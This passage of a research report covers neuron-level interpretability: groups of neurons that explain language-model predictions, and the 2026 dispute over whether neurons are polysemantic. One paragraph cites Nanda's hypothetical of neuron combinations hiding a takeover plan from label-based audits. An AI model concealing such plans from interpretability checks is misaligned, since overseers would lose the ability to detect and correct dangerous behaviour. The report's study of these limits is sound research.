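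A group passed on a prompt if it met three conditions within some set of its layers. Removing the group had to change the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones had to change it by at least as much. Keeping the group and the always-on neurons while removing everything else in those layers had to preserve the prediction, with a KL divergence of at most 0.2. If the model originally gives one word a probability of 1, a divergence of 0.7 means that probability falls to about 0.50, and a divergence of 0.2 means it falls to about 0.82.

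The middle condition is needed because some layers contribute little to a given prediction. If removing a whole layer changes nothing, any group in that layer would seem sufficient.

The search produced thousands of groups. One group of nine neurons helps the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Another group of nine, in layers 0 to 6, detects the plural ending "-s". Two neurons in layer 29 suppress the word "fraction". Removing them after "we could conceivably give" raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74. The plural group shows that neurons in early layers can do a specific job together, even though single early neurons rarely match transcoder features.

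### Six neurons for words after "an"

The most detailed example concerns the word "an", which has to come before a vowel sound. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, that after "an" promote words beginning with a vowel. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

That figure shows the group is specific to "an" but does not show how often the model relies on it. The researchers therefore took 8,000 random prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. They ablated neurons only in the six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total.

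| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word originally had an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. For example, the top word after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. The group made little difference to some common expressions, such as "to give you an example", where the earlier words already determine the next one.

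Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers, possibly because other neurons in those layers promote words that the six normally override.

This test is larger than the agreement benchmark, and more natural because its sentences come from ordinary text. It still covers only six of the model's 32 layers. The researchers left all the other MLP blocks and all the attention heads intact, and changed activations only at the last token. The six neurons can replace the MLP computation in their own layers, but the rest of the model still has to determine which word beginning with a vowel makes sense.

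### How much text the groups explain

For 10.3% of the new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found at least one group of neurons that passed the tests. A group only had to account for the contribution of a single layer, so these are partial explanations of the model's predictions. The share fell to 8.7% when one group had to cover at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to cover at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons covered 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

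The researchers tested every run of consecutive entries in a group's list of layers, so a group had several chances to pass on each prompt. A group with neurons in six layers had 21 such runs. To see how often groups would pass by luck, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups while keeping each group's size and layers, and the number of groups each neuron belonged to. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts.

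This baseline came from a smaller experiment with a million prompts, in which the real groups covered 9.94% and the shuffled ones 2.91%. Shuffling keeps the important neurons but changes which ones are grouped together, so a shuffled group might pass because one of its neurons is sufficient alone. The difference of about seven percentage points measures the benefit of grouping the right neurons together, but some of the shuffled groups' 2.91% may reflect real effects of single neurons.

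Most of the groups had limited functions. A language model sorted 5,281 of them into classes, based on the prompts on which each group passed and the studied model's predictions with and without that group.

| Class | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding back particular words | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topics | 9.0% | 3.0% |
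| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Grammar groups were few but widely used, as one would expect of rules that apply to almost any text. Retrieval and computation, the behaviours researchers most often study with circuits, accounted for only 2.9% of the explained prompts. They include recalling facts, copying from the context and arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues acknowledged that the labels may be wrong or too broad.

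For nearly 90% of prompts, the search found no group that passed. Some of these predictions may depend on too many neurons for any small group to suffice. But the search could also have missed groups that exist. It considered only the last token, so it would miss a group in which some neurons process each number in a sum where it appears and others add the numbers later. It also left out the last two layers, where attribution was spread over more neurons. A better search could therefore find passing groups for more than 10.3% of prompts.

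### Redundancy within a group

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the "an" group's six neurons on 100 prompts where the group passed. In every test, they kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers at zero, except for the always-on ones. The table shows the average KL divergence from the model's original prediction.

| Neurons of the group still active | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
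| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons changed the divergence by about 0.01 at most, while removing all six raised it by 4.5. Someone who tested each neuron separately under the same conditions would conclude that none of them matters. The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect when it alone is active, but the other five can replace it almost perfectly. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", because the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another.

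This is a measured example of the "A or B" gate, with six neurons instead of two. The redundancy also affects how large the circuit seems. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 preserve the prediction almost as well as all six, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit could stop at those two. But removing them raises the divergence only to 0.65, because the other four still largely preserve the prediction.

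Redundancy could also have hidden these neurons from the search, because its first step scores neurons using a gradient at the current activation, which can miss redundant ones. Taking the top five neurons in each layer, with no minimum score, may have helped, because a neuron with a small score can still rank high in its layer.

Other groups have no such backup. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy names from earlier in a text. In a passage about malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe, removing the group changed the next word from "Delta" to "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence on this group's prompts from 0.05 to 7.37, so testing neurons one at a time would identify that neuron immediately.

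The right size of unit can therefore differ between behaviours, even when the same method finds them in the same model. The boundaries of a group are also uncertain. At each setting, Leiden assigns a neuron to only one group, so a neuron that contributes to both grammar and copying would be missing from one of the two groups.

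## The dispute of late 2026 over whether neurons are polysemantic

A small circuit of neurons can reproduce a behaviour even if nobody can say what each neuron means. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons have a clear meaning and that researchers had misread the evidence against them. Some of that evidence came from his own work. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and had started the 2023 OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

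Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Such a company benefits if people believe that networks are easy to interpret. This makes checks by people outside the company more valuable, though it doesn't make the company's findings wrong. Cammarata called the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

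### Recursive generalization

Cammarata contrasted two explanations for a neuron with several apparent meanings. Under superposition, the combination of meanings is close to arbitrary, because the network only requires that the concepts rarely occur together. The other explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, is that a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training, as a branch grows smaller branches.

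His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, because "diy" contains "iy" and "do it yourself" means the same as "diy". But the first pattern and the last have nothing in common, so someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

He traces the idea to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote before he had watched neurons develop over training. For the new essay, he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. He reported that they had expanded into neighbouring concepts.

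Some neurons seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs when those inputs actually share a feature. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to Base64 strings and some Bengali text. The strings turned out to encode words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali also led to "pr".

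How a neuron acquired its meanings matters less for causal analysis. A researcher who ablates the "iy" neuron to study home-repair advice may also disturb the model's handling of words spelled with "iy", whether or not the two came together by accident. But if recursive generalization is right, she can at least look for side effects among related concepts instead of searching everywhere.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

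Cammarata looked again at the images that activated the cat-and-car neuron, searching for a single feature they might share, and decided within seconds that it was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

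The original reading lacked examples like these, but the new reading may still be incomplete. The images that Olah and colleagues optimised in 2020 to activate the neuron also showed furry legs, which a V shape does not obviously explain.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This is a weaker claim than calling it a V-shape neuron, because the neuron could respond to cats and cars because of their shared shape and still respond poorly to most other pointed things. Ablating the neuron could help decide between the two descriptions. If the network uses it for pointed shapes in general, removing it should also affect how the network classifies foxes and bullet trains.

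Cammarata also rejected the other well-known example from InceptionV1, in which information about cars spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs. He and Olah had thought the network stored the information there for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If he is right, the original example of superposition no longer supports it. The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in language models are a harder case, because their combination does identify something specific.

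His most direct evidence against superposition in InceptionV1 comes from retraining it. In the original model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He made architectural changes that later researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, but kept the model's size and training data the same. He then judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

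Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated concepts to share them, the smallest versions should have had the most mixed neurons. He reports that they instead had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. This is a good test for an image classifier but weaker evidence about language models, which probably have to represent many more rare concepts. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues predicted superposition mainly for such concepts.

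### What the audits counted

The essay drew most attention for its figures on language models. The table compares them with the result from 2023.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Sample | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Preliminary audits |
| Judge | GPT-4, by predicting activations | Cammarata, with newer AI tools | Cammarata and colleagues |
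| Standard | The explanation accounts for more than half of the variation in activations | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The two GPT-2 XL figures measure different properties of the same network. A neuron can have one main meaning even if nobody can predict most of its activity.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one token in 10,000, always for the same concept. On another 2% of tokens its activation is 1, for assorted reasons, and on the rest it is 0. A label that predicts every strong activation and none of the weak ones accounts for only about a third of the variation, because the weak activations are 200 times as common. This neuron would fail the 2023 standard and could pass the 2026 one. A neuron with two unrelated meanings could do the opposite, passing in 2023 if its explanation mentioned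 both meanings and failing in 2026.

Newer models can probably write better explanations than GPT-4 could, so part of the increase may be real progress in labelling. Scoring the new labels with the 2023 measure would show how much of the increase is. The sample of 500 is a smaller concern, because its margin of error is only about 4 percentage points.

The 90% for Qwen3-32B also differs from the 1.7% in both the model and the unit counted. The unit matters because an audit of poles counts a neuron as two successes if its two poles have different but clear meanings. Mowshowitz likewise warned that nobody had shown a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%.

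In the Qwen audits, about 7% of poles had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He notes that the figures depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he considered only strong activations, in small samples he had examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

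### Critics of the essay

Some of the warmest reactions came from people at OpenAI who do not work on interpretability. Mowshowitz quotes a reader, Evžen Wybitul, who noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, had only called the essay "fine". Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, but he acknowledged in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the finding and wrong about what it means.

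Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

The number of meanings one counts in the "iy" neuron depends on the definition. Someone who requires all of a neuron's responses to share a property would count at least two, while someone who accepts a chain of related steps would count one. A judge who accepts any plausible chain will rarely call a neuron polysemantic. Cammarata thinks it matters little where one draws this line and cares more about why the meanings share a neuron. Watching a neuron develop during training is better evidence of that than a judge's opinion of the finished neuron, since it can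 show whether the neuron began responding to "do it yourself" after "diy".

The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. This allows a concept such as "the V shape shared by cats and cars". But the survey still describes individual neurons as often responding strongly to concepts that people would see as unrelated, and attributes this to superposition.

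Nanda's other objection, reported by Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have the whole picture. This would be a problem even if every label were correct. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could take part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Researchers would get no warning of this from either label. The objection matters most to people who want to rule out dangerous behaviour. Someone who wants to know which neurons determine whether a model writes "is" or "are" can accept more gaps.

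Other researchers doubted that the essay had made the main problems easier. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because labeling a neuron doesn't explain how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

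### Finding a label for a neuron

The dispute combines three questions: whether someone can find a label that fits a neuron's strongest activations, whether the label also covers the weaker ones, and whether it predicts what happens when a researcher changes the neuron. Cammarata's audits mainly address labelling. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that appeared on 10 November, has evidence on all three from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Cammarata is one of its five authors, all of whom are at Goodfire.

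They partly avoided the argument over which concepts are related. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later parts of the model use its output. They then clustered these small circuits into modes, so that two texts belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal importance. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

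Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their method still requires judgement, because any clustering method needs a rule for how similar two circuits must be to be grouped together. But it bases that judgement on the network's connections and relies less on what a person finds natural.

AI research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because a random passage will seldom have anything to do with Colorado. Accuracy on a balanced test can also overstate how useful a description is for a neuron that is rarely active. If 1% of passages activate the neuron and the description is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of text, it will produce about five false alarms for every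 correct detection.

In a more demanding test, a model used the descriptions to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured what activates the neurons most strongly, but it doesn't show what they respond to when they activate more weakly.

### Whether weak activations matter

If weak activations have little effect, a neuron's label doesn't need to account for them. Tigges and colleagues tested whether weak activations matter by keeping the strongest activations for each token and setting the remaining 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their effect near the extremes of their own range, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

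"Weak" has two senses in these results. The ablation compared different neurons on the same token, while the percentiles compare one neuron's activations across many tokens. The ablation may therefore remove a neuron at its own maximum if that maximum is low compared with its neighbours' activations. It shows that the model can do without most of its neurons on any given token, but not that every neuron's weak activations are noise.

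An average can also hide concentrated damage. If the loss doubled on 2.9% of typical text and stayed the same elsewhere, the average would also rise by 2.9%. A researcher studying a particular behaviour has to check whether the damage falls on examples of that behaviour.

All of these figures come from one model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a test of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense (without separate experts). According to the post, in the Qwen model Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token and did not change the shared expert that processes every token. For the new test, inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

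In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has roughly 35 times as many in total. Both sides can use this result, because activity becomes sparser with size, as Goodfire's argument would suggest, but the number of neurons to explain for each token goes up.

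Even the lower share is almost three times the 7.8% that the Qwen model needed. The models' designs may explain part of that gap. A mixture-of-experts model already leaves out most of its neurons when it chooses experts for a token, and the shared expert that Tigges and colleagues left intact may have made up for some of the damage.

In Shabalin and Piotrowski's sorting test, neurons did noticeably worse than transcoder features once the excerpts included weaker activations, which points to the same gap in the labels. If weak activations matter little to the output, the gap is mostly a problem for people who want to describe neurons completely. It becomes a problem for causal analysis when many weak activations add up, or when an intervention pushes a neuron to a level where its label no longer applies.

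### Predicting an intervention from a label

Most labels describe when a neuron is active. To predict the effect of an intervention, a researcher also needs to know how the neuron changes the output. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that neurons had little or none of the causal effect that GPT-4's most confident labels suggested.

Tigges and colleagues came closer to testing this by replacing a neuron with its description. They ablated the neuron, had a model estimate its strong activations token by token from the description alone, and measured how much of the increase in loss those estimates reversed. On average, they reversed 73% of the most that any such replacement could. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and a perfect replacement could remove 0.08 of this, the description would remove about 0.058.

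This is a causal test and is harder than detection, because the estimates have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. But the replacement keeps the neuron's original output weights, so a description can do well by predicting when the neuron is active, even if it contains no information about how the neuron affects the model's output.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, examine neurons' effects on the model's output. They describe a neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but it has the same effect in both prompts.

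The neuron's published description, which Choi and colleagues generated, doesn't mention "John". The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output weights to the residual stream. A researcher who relied on the description would not predict that ablating the neuron makes "John" less likely. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron has a milder version of this problem. His tool looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that some of the apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat".

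Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is evidence from outside Goodfire that neurons have clear effects. A neuron can still promote different things on different occasions, since its positive and negative activations have opposite effects. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

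Facts were harder to disrupt by intervening on one neuron. The model usually got a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. Their labels would help a researcher understand how the model recalls the fact, but she could not use them to pick a single neuron to ablate, since there may be no single neuron that suffices.
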